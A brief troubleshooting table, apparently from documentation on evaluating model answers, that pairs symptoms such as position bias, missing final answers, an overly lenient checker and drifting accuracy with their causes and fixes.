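| The winning option changes when the options change order | Position bias | Shuffle the options for each sample |
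| Many samples have no final answer | The length limit is too low or the format is unclear | Raise the limit or fix the format |
| A person rejects answers that the checker accepted | The checker is too lenient | Improve the checker and reset the threshold |
| Accepted answers become less accurate over time | The questions or the model have changed | Repeat the test with recent questions |
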